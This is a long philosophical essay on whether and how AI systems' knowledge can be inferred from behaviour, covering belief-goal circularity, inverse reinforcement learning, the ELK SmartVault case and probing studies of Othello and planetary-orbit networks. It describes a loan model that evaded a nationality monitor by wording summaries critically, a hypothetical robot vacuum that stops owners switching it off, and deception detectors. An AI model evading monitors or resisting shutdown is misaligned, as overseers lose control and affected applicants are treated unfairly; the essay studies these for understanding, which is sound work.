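Block's enormous table of prepared responses would therefore pass. No real machine could hold that table, and the number of possible goals grows extremely fast with their depth, but the proof uses only about as many questions for each probability as there are attempts in the bet. For the vacuum's ten attempts, in an environment with 2,000 probabilities, that comes to some 20,000 first moves, which would fit easily on a cheap memory chip. Steering the vacuum back to each place would take a little more storage. The observer can therefore recover a model from the machine's success at the goals in the proof, but that success doesn't show that the machine has one state that serves many projects, as Evans required of a belief. To show that, the machine would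 have to succeed at far more goals than it could store answers for.

The method can also miss knowledge. An agent might have an excellent model but plan badly with it, so its choices would reveal little. Researchers might still find the model by looking inside the agent, for example by searching a neural network's internal activity for signs of what it represents. But Richens and colleagues point out that their method needs no access to the inside, so it could work on a system whose owner keeps its workings private.

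The method recovers the true behaviour of the environment. If the vacuum is wrong about the sill, it will do badly on the bets, and the theorem will not apply. Richens and colleagues show that the same procedure can recover an agent's own model, even a mistaken one, if the agent's choices are nearly the best according to that model. But this version assumes that the agent has a model, which the original version was meant to prove. In both versions, the observer also sets the agent's goals, which nobody can do with a machine that already has goals of its own.

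## Circularity: inferring beliefs and goals from the same behaviour

An observer who can't set a machine's goals has to infer them, most obviously from its behaviour, which is also the evidence for what it knows. If a man walks into heavy rain without an umbrella, we can't tell from that alone whether he doesn't know it is raining or knows and doesn't mind getting wet.

This problem leads to an argument against the action-guidance definition:

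1. A system knows a fact only if its actions reach its goals because the fact holds. So we need its goals to find out what it knows.
2. We find out its goals by watching what it does.
3. What it does reveals its goals only if we know what it believes. The man's walk is evidence that he doesn't mind rain only if he knows that it is raining.
4. So we need its beliefs to find its goals and its goals to find its beliefs, and we can find neither first.

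Even if we can't infer beliefs without knowing goals, or goals without knowing beliefs, we might still be able to infer both together. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, we can't work out either of them, but if we also learn that they differ by 4, we can work out both. The circularity argument doesn't show whether behaviour gives us enough clues to do the same with beliefs and goals.

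### Three complaints

People who call the definition circular may mean that it defines knowledge in terms of goals and goals in terms of knowledge. It would do this if, for example, we said that people want a drink when they tend to do whatever they believe will get them one. It doesn't if a goal is a target set in Flint's sense, the outcomes that a system tends to reach, because we can define a target set without referring to knowledge or belief.

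They may instead mean that the same behaviour fits many pairs of beliefs and goals. One pair may be correct, but we can't tell which by watching the system. A new definition wouldn't help. We would need other evidence or further assumptions.

Or they may mean that a goal is only an observer's choice, so the system has no goal of its own to find. Virgo and colleagues come close to this view in their regulator theorem, where the observer imposes the good set on the system. For a robot, the good set might come from its designer's specification. For an organism, they call it "a fiction" that stands in for what a biologist knows or suspects about the organism's evolutionary history.

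Choosing a goal doesn't make everything else a matter of choice, however. Which key is right depends on which door we want to open, but once we have named the door, our opinion makes no difference. Similarly, once we have named staying intact as the goal, a robot vacuum either does or doesn't have a state that keeps it intact because there is a staircase in the hall. This reply is enough for someone who wants to know what the vacuum could do, but it doesn't show what the vacuum is trying to do, since naming a goal doesn't make a machine pursue it.

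### Two people who bet alike

The same behaviour can fit more than one pair of beliefs and goals. Carla sells ice cream and earns nothing on wet days, so an extra pound is worth three times as much to her when it rains as when it's dry. She thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 1/4. Dev has a salary, values an extra pound equally whatever the weather, and thinks the chance of rain is 1/2. Both would accept the same small bets on rain.

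Someone offers them a bet that pays £x if it rains and £y if it stays dry, where a negative number is a loss. Its expected value is:

- for Carla, 1/4 × 3x + 3/4 × y = 3/4 × (x + y)
- for Dev, 1/2 × x + 1/2 × y = 1/2 × (x + y)

Carla and Dev both accept a bet when x + y is greater than zero. Every bet is worth one and a half times as much to Carla as to Dev, so they also rank all bets the same way.

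| If it rains | If it stays dry | Value to Carla | Value to Dev | What both do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win £10 | Lose £5 | 3.75 | 2.50 | Accept |
| Win £10 | Lose £12 | −1.50 | −1.00 | Refuse |
| Lose £8 | Win £10 | 1.50 | 1.00 | Accept |

Their choices depend only on the probability they give each kind of weather multiplied by the value they place on money in that weather. We can therefore change the probability as much as we like without changing their choices, provided that we change the value to compensate. Someone who was 99% sure of rain, but valued money 99 times as much on a dry day as on a wet one, would also make the same bets as Dev.

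Economists have known about this problem for decades. The standard method for inferring people's beliefs from their choices comes from a theorem that Leonard Savage published in 1954. In *Do bets reveal beliefs?* (2015), Baccelli tests it on an example from a letter the game theorist Robert Aumann sent to Savage. Mr Smith's wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. He thinks her chances are even, but he would enjoy money only half as much without her. He would therefore bet on the operation in the same way as someone who values money equally either way and thinks it has a 2/3 chance of success. If nothing would matter to him after her death, he would bet as though the operation were certain to succeed.

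Some changes in what people value do show up in their bets. Suppose that losing his wife would make Mr Smith more cautious, so that large sums appealed to him less. On Baccelli's figures, the operation has a 50% chance of failing, and we can compare a bet on failure with a bet on an event that has a 10% chance and can happen only if the operation succeeds. Mr Smith prefers to bet on the 10% event when £100 is at stake, but on failure when £9 is at stake. Which event seems more likely to him can't depend on the stake, so an observer would know that his bets don't simply reveal his beliefs, whereas Carla's bets show no such inconsistency.

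Savage's theorem assigns a person a single set of probabilities because it assumes that an outcome has the same value whatever else happens. Baccelli concludes that without this assumption, choices reveal hardly anything about beliefs, except that people give some chance to any event whose payoffs affect their choices. To learn more, we need to know preferences that people can't express by choosing. For example, we could ask Carla and Dev how they would bet if the chance of rain were 1/2. Carla would say she'd risk up to £3 to win £1 on rain, and Dev would say only £1. But we would have to take their word for it, because nobody can set the chance of rain to 1/2 and offer them the bet.

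New evidence doesn't immediately distinguish Carla from Dev. Suppose they see clouds that are four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one. Carla's estimate rises from 25% to 57% and Dev's from 50% to 80%, and both will now risk up to £4 to win £1 on rain.

Years of weather records would let us tell them apart. If it rains on a quarter of all days, Dev's estimate will eventually fall to about 1/4 and he will stop betting on rain at even odds, while Carla will keep betting. But this works only if we assume that both learn from experience. Otherwise, Carla could be someone who values money equally in all weathers and never learns how rarely it rains.

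### When the agent may be irrational

If people can learn badly or reason poorly, their behaviour is consistent with far more combinations of beliefs and goals. Armstrong and Mindermann proved an extreme version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe a person by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner covers everything that affects how the person's goals lead to actions, including false beliefs, biases and poor memory. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's policy perfectly and so can learn nothing more by watching.

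Their first theorem is that every policy is compatible with every reward function, because for any policy there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy.

Suppose Anna goes to the cupboard, takes out a cookie and eats it. The table gives four descriptions of her in these terms and what the action-guidance definition would imply about each.

| What Anna wants | How she chooses | Does she know where the cookies are? |
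|---|---|---|
| Cookies | Sensibly | Yes |
| Nothing in particular | She would do the same whatever she wanted | No, because she has no goal to reach |
| To make exactly these movements in this kitchen | She does whatever she wants most at that moment | No, because the movements would satisfy her even if the cupboard were empty |
| To avoid cookies | She always picks the worst option by her own standards | No, because her actions never reach her goal |

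A natural response is to prefer the simplest description. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a planner and a reward function, and they argue that this doesn't help:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can work out the policy by applying one to the other, which takes very little extra code. So no description can be much simpler than the policy itself.
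2. Anyone who has the policy can produce the second and third descriptions of Anna with a few lines of code. These are therefore among the simplest descriptions possible.
3. Anyone who has the sensible description can produce the fourth by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function. So the two are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible description is more complex than the simplest ones, because it has to specify exactly how a person is irrational. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. An accurate description would have to include many such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds. Armstrong and Mindermann present this claim about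 complexity as a conjecture. Simplicity also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible description was a single character. But even if the conjecture is false, we still can't use simplicity to determine whether Anna likes cookies or hates them.

The success condition of the action-guidance definition only partly solves this problem. If we prefer the goals that a system actually reaches, we can rule out the interpretation that Anna hates cookies, but not the interpretation that she wants only to make the movements she makes, because she always reaches that goal.

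Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people nevertheless judge one another's wants and mistakes all the time, and their judgements often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they are likely to make, and that nobody could learn these assumptions from behaviour alone.

### Two corners of a triangle

Richens and colleagues place the environment, an agent's goal and its policy at the corners of a triangle. Planning derives a policy from an environment and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a policy and an environment, and their own theorem recovers the environment from a policy and a goal. They call the policy their method's only input, but a policy in their sense covers every goal, so the goals are already part of it. Someone who sees only an agent's actions can't recover both of the other corners.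 Carla and Dev, for example, make the same bets but have different beliefs and values.

Even when two of beliefs, goals and behaviour are known, inferring the third requires further assumptions. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from behaviour. A common approach is to assume that people's beliefs about the effects of their actions are correct, estimate those effects from data, and then infer the rewards. If an assumption used to infer the rewards is wrong, the estimated rewards may be wrong even though the model fits the behaviour perfectly.

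Some goals are also impossible to tell apart in a single environment. Suppose a robot vacuum gets one point for each patch of dirt it cleans. A second vacuum gets the same points, plus five whenever it drives towards the kitchen from the hall and minus five whenever it drives back. Both must finish at a dock in the hall, so the extra points cancel out and both vacuums take the same route. But if someone shuts the kitchen door, the first vacuum gives up on the kitchen, while the second drives at the door again and again, collecting five points each time.

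*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to determine the rewards, up to a constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two. This helps with the vacuums if they choose well in both houses, but not with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because a planner that ignores rewards can fit any behaviour in any number of environments.

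Inferring beliefs from a policy and a goal has limits too, as Bellot, Richens and Everitt showed in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025). They found these limits even though they assumed that the observer knows the agent's goal, that the agent always does what it believes is best, and that its beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where the observer watches it.

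In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and a patient's blood pressure affects the result. Doctors then want to use the system for patients who also take a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a particular level. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the disease that are both consistent with everything the observer has seen. The table shows how many patients would do well under each model.

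| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, both models | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

For ordinary patients, the system will choose treatment B whichever model it has learned. For patients on the second drug, it will choose B if it has learned the first model and A if it has learned the second. The observer can work out that the system must rate B somewhere between 40 points worse and 80 points better than A for these patients, but can't predict which it will choose. In other cases, the same method can rule out some decisions. Bellot and colleagues also prove that behaviour alone can't show whether an AI believes its decisions are fair or harmful.

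Observers can also find beliefs and goals where there may be none. Richens and colleagues note that theorems like Savage's may let us assign a world model and a set of values to an agent that acts completely at random, for example by saying that it doesn't care what happens. But an agent doesn't have to learn anything about the world to act at random. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it shows what an agent must have learned to succeed, whereas Savage's shows only which beliefs would fit its choices.

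### Finding the goals some other way

We may be able to learn a system's goals from its history, without interpreting its behaviour. This works fairly well for animals. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda observe that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating are reasonable guesses about what an animal wants in most situations, so we can often infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, we are unsure of both its goals and its beliefs. The obvious guess is that its goal is to do well on its training objective, but they compare this with saying that every animal's goal is to leave as many descendants as possible, which we don't expect animals to think about. A system's history shows what selection or training rewarded, which may not be what guides its actions now.

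We might instead take the goal from the designer. For a thermostat, that goal is the temperature on its dial, which is clearly the right goal to use when asking whether it works. But suppose a robot vacuum has learned enough human psychology to stop its owners from switching it off, and this doesn't make the floors any cleaner. If we take its goal to be the designer's, a clean floor, the action-guidance definition doesn't count what it has learned as knowledge, even though this is the kind of knowledge that worried Flint.

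We can treat survival as a system's goal without appealing to its history or its designer, but survival is the wrong goal for many machines, as the example of the vacuum's record of the dirt showed.

Another proposal is to test the system on many goals. A reader of *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski's 2022 essay relating the ELK problem to the philosophy of meaning, suggested comparing Alice's knowledge with Bob's by giving Alice Bob's preferences and seeing how well she does by his standards. Someone replied that this "relies on a magic goal/belief division", because we would already have to know how to change Alice's goals without changing her beliefs. The reader agreed, and thought the problem would have been obvious to anyone who imagined transferring knowledge between a bird and a dog.

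The objection matters less for a machine that accepts instructions. The theorems about agents with many goals apply to a robot vacuum that does well at the tasks we set it, whether or not it also has a goal of its own. Failure is harder to interpret, because the machine may not know how to do the task or may not want to.

Looking inside the system might let us distinguish beliefs from goals. If Carla's brain stored the chance of rain and the value of money separately, we could tell which was which by watching them change. The chance of rain should change when clouds gather, and the value of money when her bank balance falls. This assumes that beliefs follow evidence, as the weather records did, and that she stores the two separately. A simple learning machine might store only how well each action has worked in the past. That combines the two, so nothing inside the machine would correspond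 to either one alone.

Researchers who think they have found a model of the world inside a neural network often test it by changing that part of the network and checking whether the system behaves as it would if the world had changed in the same way. Richens and colleagues warn that this risks circular reasoning. Researchers who use the test assume that the system would respond sensibly to such a change, which is close to assuming that it already has a causal model of the world.

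Smith and colleagues found a similar difficulty with programs that try to detect deception from a model's internal activity. To check such a detector, researchers need examples that they can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and labelling them requires judging what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

### Attributing both at once

Some philosophers accept that we can't identify beliefs before goals or goals before beliefs, and don't see this as a problem. Donald Davidson held that an interpreter has to work out what people believe, want and mean all together, and can start only by assuming that they are mostly right and mostly consistent. David Lewis asked how the complete physical facts about a person could determine what that person believes and wants. He answered that the correct beliefs and desires are those that best fit a set of constraints, including that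 people believe what their evidence supports and want what someone with their upbringing could reasonably want. Dennett's intentional stance also involves attributing beliefs and desires together.

This approach handles the earlier examples well. Carla sells ice cream and lives where it rains on a quarter of days. It is far more reasonable to suppose that she knows the weather and needs money when it rains than that she values money equally in all weather and has never noticed how dry it is. It is also more reasonable to suppose that Anna likes cookies than that she hates them and always does the opposite of what she wants. In both cases, we use what we know about people in general as well as what we have seen Carla and Anna do.

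That knowledge is much less useful for an unfamiliar machine, because we can't assume that it wants what a reasonable person would want. We can still assume that it is mostly right about things that it has often encountered and that affect how well it does. This gives us some of its beliefs, which we can use to look for its goals. But this assumption is little help in rare or new situations, such as the one involving the second drug in Bellot and colleagues' example.

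The interpreter can also be wrong. Philosophers often imagine a "radical interpreter" who knows every physical fact but doesn't yet know what anybody means. In *ELK Thought Dump*, Demski prefers to imagine an ordinary person, Alice, judging which of Bob's beliefs are true. She can compare them only with her own beliefs, so her mistakes about the world lead her to misjudge what Bob knows.

Several interpretations may also work equally well. Smith and colleagues, who adopt Dennett's view for practical purposes, give the example of someone who arrives at the office and says that they left their keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe they left it on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere flat. If so, there will sometimes be no fact about what a system knows either. This matters little for a keycard, but it would be harder to accept if two interpretations fitted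 a machine equally well and only one of them were harmless.

### Machines with unknown goals

People ask what an AI system knows partly because they are unsure of its goals. They rarely ask this about a thermostat, because its purpose is clear. The question matters most when an AI system might be deceiving them, and accusing it of deception involves claims about both its beliefs and its goals. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else in order to achieve some outcome.

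In one of their examples, researchers trained a model to assess loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a second copy read the summary and made the decision. The researchers deliberately biased the training data, so the model earned more reward if it favoured applicants of certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch.

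The model may have understood what the monitor was looking for and found a way round it, or training may simply have given it a habit of writing critically about certain people. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely because the task was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to tell.

If we take the reward as the model's goal, the action-guidance definition doesn't distinguish the two explanations. In both, the wording depends on the model's internal state and earns the reward because the monitor looks only for explicit mentions. The definition therefore implies that the model knows what the monitor misses, even if the model has only a habit.

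We could learn more by changing the facts while keeping the goal the same. Smith and colleagues suggest this kind of test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned only that whining opens the door. Similarly, we could tell the model that the monitor now also penalises critical language and see whether its summaries change without further training.

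Such tests are difficult to run on language models. Smith and colleagues point out that changing a model's instructions can change its beliefs or lead it to play a role. In an ordinary conversation, a model only produces text, so we can't see whether its actions contradict what it says. They expect models that use tools and carry out tasks to provide better evidence.

Even then, a positive result would be more informative than a negative one. If the summaries changed to suit each new version of the monitor, the model would have to be using information about the monitor, whatever the model's goals were. If they stayed the same, the model might have failed to understand the change, or it might have understood and had some reason not to show it. We couldn't rule out the second possibility without knowing its goals.

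## Predictors that have no goals

Some machines seem to know a great deal without having goals. A weather model can predict that a storm will reach the coast on Tuesday without preferring any outcome. A language model, a neural network that continues text, can finish "The capital of Poland is" with the right city without having any goal that involves the city. The SmartVault's predictor forecasts what the camera watching the diamond will show, while a separate search procedure picks the actions.

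The action-guidance definition doesn't apply to a machine that predicts but has no goals unless we can find a goal for it. We could say that its goal is to predict accurately, or borrow the goal of whatever uses its predictions, such as a person reading a forecast. We could also ask what the machine would do if it had a goal. Or we could conclude that it has information but no knowledge.

### Accurate prediction as the goal

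During pretraining, its main period of training, a language model receives part of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. The training program then adjusts the network's connections to make the actual next word more probable. The definition allows goals that somebody else sets, so low prediction error seems to qualify as a goal, just as the thermostat's dial setting did.

This account works well for the SmartVault. When the predictor correctly forecasts that a tampered camera will keep showing the diamond after it has been stolen, the forecast depends on a state that reflects the tampering, and it is accurate because of the tampering. The predictor therefore knows about the tampering.

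Models that predict text are a more awkward case. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that few people hear about it for a while. Suppose 95% of new texts still name Warsaw and 5% name Kraków. If we measure error by surprisal, a model that gives Warsaw a probability of 95% has an average error of 0.29 bits, while a model that gives Kraków 95% has an average error of 4.11 bits. Pretraining would correct the second model, even though it is right about Poland. If low error is the goal, "Warsaw" succeeds because people write it, so what the model knows is a fact about people's writing.

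A model might still need to represent the world to predict what people write. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the next word in a physics textbook. Williams gives a subtler case, where a model has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might start from the true capitals and work out which mistakes this writer would make, or it might rely only on which words tend to occur together. We could not tell which from its success.

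Williams suggests a way to find out. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", so the pattern of words differs from the pattern of capitals. Researchers could adjust the model's inner states to match one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improves its predictions. Chen and colleagues came close to this in 2023. They found states in two language models that tracked a city's latitude and longitude, and when they pushed these states away from the correct values, the models got worse at naming the city's country. Williams notes that they scored the answers by whether they were true, although both models had learned only to produce probable text, and that they did not run the same test on word patterns.

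Low error is a target of the training process, but the finished network no longer pursues it. Once training ends, the connections stay fixed, and nothing in the network responds to its errors. Flint's square-root program recovers if someone overwrites its estimate, but a language model with damaged connections keeps predicting badly.

### The functions that training confers

Teleosemantics offers a less arbitrary way to choose the goal, by identifying the effects that explain why the network now behaves as it does. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) call next-word prediction a language model's proximate function. They ask whether the model also has an ultimate function, a broader job that it does by predicting words. That job concerns the world only if the model's success depends on how the world is.

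They argue that pretraining generally doesn't provide such a function, and that richer data wouldn't help. They imagine implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A network that learned to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but its task would still be to continue a recording. They make a tentative exception for games. The rules of a game determine which moves can come next, so a network that learned the rules because they were the best way to predict game transcripts might acquire the function of predicting legal moves.

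Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that training on human feedback after pretraining gives a language model the function of making true statements, however often it fails. People rank several of the model's answers to the same question, a second network learns to predict these rankings, and the model then learns to give answers that the second network scores highly. On their account, the model acquires the function because truthfulness is usually one of the standards for the rankings. Williams reaches much the same conclusion. Pretraining would never correct a false sentence that was also the most likely one, but raters can mark it down because it is false.

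Goldstein and Levinstein see less need for this extra step. Training keeps connections that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce, so training can select for tracking the world if that reduces error. This seems right, because a means can have a function of its own. Hearts exist because they helped animals survive, but their function is still to pump blood. Likewise, if a model predicts text using a state that tracks real capitals, that state's function is to track capitals. Experiments like the one Williams proposes could test whether any model has such a state. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models act consistently enough to have beliefs and desires.

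Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about pretraining. A model could learn to predict texts in an invented language whose words stood for nothing, and nobody would say that it had learned about the world. But he doubts that feedback changes this. Pretraining produces nearly all of the abilities that make people wonder whether a model means anything, so it would be odd if a comparatively minor step at the end gave its words meaning. This is a good reason to suspect that our impression of knowledge comes from something other than feedback. It is a weaker argument against the function itself, which in teleosemantics depends on what a process selected for and not on how much it improved performance.

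The raters are a bigger difficulty because they can reward only what they believe to be true. If they haven't heard about Kraków, they will reward "Warsaw". Christiano and colleagues make the same point about the reporter in the SmartVault, the extra output that answers questions about the diamond. If the people who label its training examples ever make a mistake, training favours a reporter that predicts what a person would conclude, because such a reporter reproduces the mistake. Human feedback may therefore give a model the function of saying what careful raters would accept. That function extends beyond text, but it is connected to the world only through the raters' opinions.

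### Borrowing a goal from the user

If a farmer reads a storm warning and covers the seedlings, the farmer's action depends on the weather model's state and succeeds because the storm comes. The model doesn't need a goal, because its user has one. But the knowledge then seems to belong to the farmer and the model together, just as the cash machine counted as knowing a customer's balance only when we included the guard as part of it. A forecast that nobody reads, like the sunken map, guides no action.

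The search procedure is the obvious consumer in the SmartVault, but it receives only the predicted video from the predictor, not the state that reflects the tampering. We could instead look for a consumer inside the predictor, which Christiano and colleagues picture as first inferring what is happening and then extracting a video from that. The extracting step does use the state about tampering, but its function is to produce an accurate video, so the goal is again accurate prediction.

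A robot is a more active consumer than a video screen. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot can carry out. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this doesn't connect the language model's own states to apples, because the robot's successes and failures never change the model. The steps are also instructions, such as "pick up the apple", which are neither true nor false.

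Grindrod thinks people's use of language is enough to give a model's sentences meaning. On Millikan's theory, speakers keep reusing a word because it does something useful between speaker and hearer. A language model reproduces words in ways shaped by that history, unlike an ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand. Grindrod's second argument draws on Gareth Evans. People who have met a named person can add to what a community knows about that person, and everyone else can still use the name. On this view, a model can refer to Aristotle as we do, by relying on what others have passed on. This is a plausible account of what the printed sentence means, but it shows little about what the model knows, because a tourist reading from a phrasebook also produces meaningful sentences.

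### Giving the predictor a goal

Tolman's rats learned a maze before they had any reason to use what they learned, and experimenters found out what the rats knew by putting food at the end. We could treat predictors the same way and count as knowledge whatever they would use if they had a goal.

A well-known 2022 experiment showed that a predictor's states could at least guide its predictions. As Goldstein and Levinstein describe it, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a board game in which players place black and white discs. They gave it no board or rules, but it learned to give legal moves a high probability. The researchers then used a probe, a small separate network used to read a fact from another network's inner activity. The probe could tell whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%.

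A probe might succeed even if the network doesn't use the board. The activity might record only the list of moves, with the probe learning the rules and working out where the discs are. To test whether the network used the board, Li and colleagues edited the activity as if a disc had changed colour, and the network's predictions changed to match the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach. If the goal is to predict moves, the network meets the conditions for knowing where the discs are.

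In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks trained on Othello use the board when given a new task. They trained several kinds of network on 20 million games, then briefly trained each one further (fine-tuning) on small made-up tasks whose answers depended only on the board. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that uses the board should give the same answer for each sequence. On a measure of this consistency, where 1 is perfect, a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, scored 0.703. An identical network not first trained on the games scored 0.708. Other types scored a good deal higher when first trained on the games, but all of them became worse at giving different answers for different boards.

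The reason seems to be that they treated boards as the same if the same moves were legal on them. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got discs wrong in ways that left the legal moves unchanged. The action-guidance definition would lead us to expect this. A network that only has to predict moves doesn't need to tell apart boards that allow the same ones, just as Kolchinsky and Wolpert's forager didn't need to know which of three nearby places held the food.

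The same team ran a larger experiment on planets. They used Newton's laws to simulate planets orbiting stars, and recorded the positions as 10 million sequences, each for a different solar system. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 is a perfect fit).

They then gave it a task that Newton could have done, which was to work out the gravitational force on a planet:

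1. They fine-tuned the network on forces in our own solar system, showing it 1% of the true values. Its answers for the rest were poor.
2. They fine-tuned it again on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems.
3. They took five separate samples of solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best fitted the network's answers in each.

Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found five different formulas, all nonsense, and three did not include distance. When the researchers gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law every time.

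Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word, so at the start of training neighbouring positions were no more related than distant ones. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead, and added noise to the past positions during training to make the network tolerate small errors. They also varied how many past positions the network received, because Newton's laws need only the last two. They then probed the network for the force on the planet and the shape of its elliptical orbit.

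| Past positions the network could see | Fit for the force (R²) | Fit for the shape of the orbit (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Given a long history, the network seems to fit an ellipse and continue the curve, as Johannes Kepler did before Newton. It also predicted better than the network that represented forces. So the more accurate predictor doesn't always have the knowledge that would be most useful for other purposes. However, Liu and colleagues relied on probes, which show only that information can be read from a network, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use it.

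Both results suggest we have to say which goal we mean. The orbit network knew where planets would go, but it did not know what force acts on them, or at least could not use this when the task called for it. The problem with this approach is that giving a network a goal usually means training it further, and the training may supply the knowledge we meant to test for. A rat, by contrast, has to learn only that there is food at the end of the maze. Vafa and colleagues dealt with this in the Othello tests by fine-tuning an untrained network on the same tasks, which serves the same purpose as the fresh start in Flint's transplant test.

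Sometimes instructions are enough to give a predictor a task that concerns the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which researchers showed the language model GPT-3 the numerical codes that computers use for a few colours, then asked for the codes of others. It answered well with no change to its connections. Whether an answer was right depended on the colours themselves, so the model had a task of this kind for as long as the conversation lasted.

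### Facts that never reach the output

Several studies from 2026 found information in language models' internal states that their answers did not reflect. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that had to judge whether conclusions followed from their premises. It always answered "yes" and was right half the time, because half of the conclusions did not follow. But before answering, the model computes one score for "yes" and another for "no". Ranking the conclusions by the gap between these scores separated valid from invalid ones well, with a result of 0.887 out of 1. Treating a small gap as a "no" would have been far more accurate than the model's answers.

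*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) reports something similar for questions about cause and effect whose answers defy common sense. The inner states showed which way the evidence pointed, but the yes-or-no answers did not. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) tested a pure predictor of classical Chinese. Its perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, was 2.39 times as high for invented historical events as for real ones. Yet its writing expressed more doubt about questions it could answer than about those it couldn't. This happened because expressions of doubt are a matter of style in classical texts, so it isn't a mistake for a machine whose only task is to continue such texts.

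The gap between states and answers may depend on the kind of question. *Structured but Silent* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found a gap, but *The Shape of Wisdom* (2026) cites work in which the gap almost disappeared on standard tests of general knowledge.

On a strict reading of the dependence condition, the model that always says "yes" doesn't know which conclusions are valid, since its answer never varies. We could say it has the information but not the knowledge. *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), a study of models that take in both images and text, is similarly cautious, because a probe may use information that the model itself cannot, so the probe's success doesn't show that the model has solved the problem. The study therefore tests whether copying inner states from questions the model got right into similar ones it got wrong corrects the answer.

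But saying that every predictor has "information and no knowledge" loses a distinction we need. It puts the SmartVault's predictor in the same class as the go-kart's hard drive of sensor readings, even though the hard drive holds a record of what has happened and the predictor can forecast the results of actions nobody has tried. The verdict also depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, apply five philosophical definitions to language models. Under one, taken from the philosopher J. L. Austin, knowing something means having a belief that leads to correct and relevant predictions, so a pure predictor could qualify. It would have to get related facts right too. For example, a model that knows which Miami football team Lionel Messi plays for should also believe that he lives in Miami. In their survey of about a hundred people, mostly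 philosophers and computer scientists, the two professions preferred different definitions.

### Which states are beliefs?

The philosopher Derek Shiller has raised a problem for eliciting latent knowledge that would remain even if we could train an honest reporter. An AI system may represent many things it doesn't believe. To protect the diamond, it might keep track of what a thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what another very capable AI with access to the same sensors would think. In training, the views of that imagined AI might almost always match the system's own. A reporter that had learned to report the imagined AI's views would be right until they differed from the system's.

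Shiller gives another example, a system made of many specialised parts, each with its own opinion, where what the system believes depends on all of them together. For a time, asking one pivotal senator was a good way to find out what the US Senate would do, but that stopped working when the balance of the parties changed. A reporter might similarly rely on one part of the system.

Some beliefs may not be stored anywhere in the system, so the reporter would have to infer them from what the system does represent. People do this when they work out how much time has passed between two scenes in a film, or when they write a book report after skipping some chapters. Shiller worries that we don't know how to tell good inference from bad in a system we don't understand.

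For a system that acts, the definition helps somewhat to distinguish its own beliefs from its representations of other people's beliefs, because its own beliefs are the states its choices rely on. A guard's false belief affects those choices only as a fact about the guard. A pure predictor makes no choices, and it needs the guard's opinion to forecast what the guard will do just as much as it needs the diamond's position to forecast what the camera will show. We can still tell which state tracks which fact by changing one fact and leaving the other alone. If someone secretly swaps the diamond for a fake, a state that tracks the diamond should change, and a state that tracks the guard's opinion should not.

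### Questioning the SmartVault's predictor

Suppose the owner of the SmartVault wants to find out whether the predictor knows of any tampering. A test for information alone would be too broad, because a clever enough probe can extract facts that the predictor never uses. Restricting the test to information the search procedure uses would exclude too much, because that procedure works only with the video.

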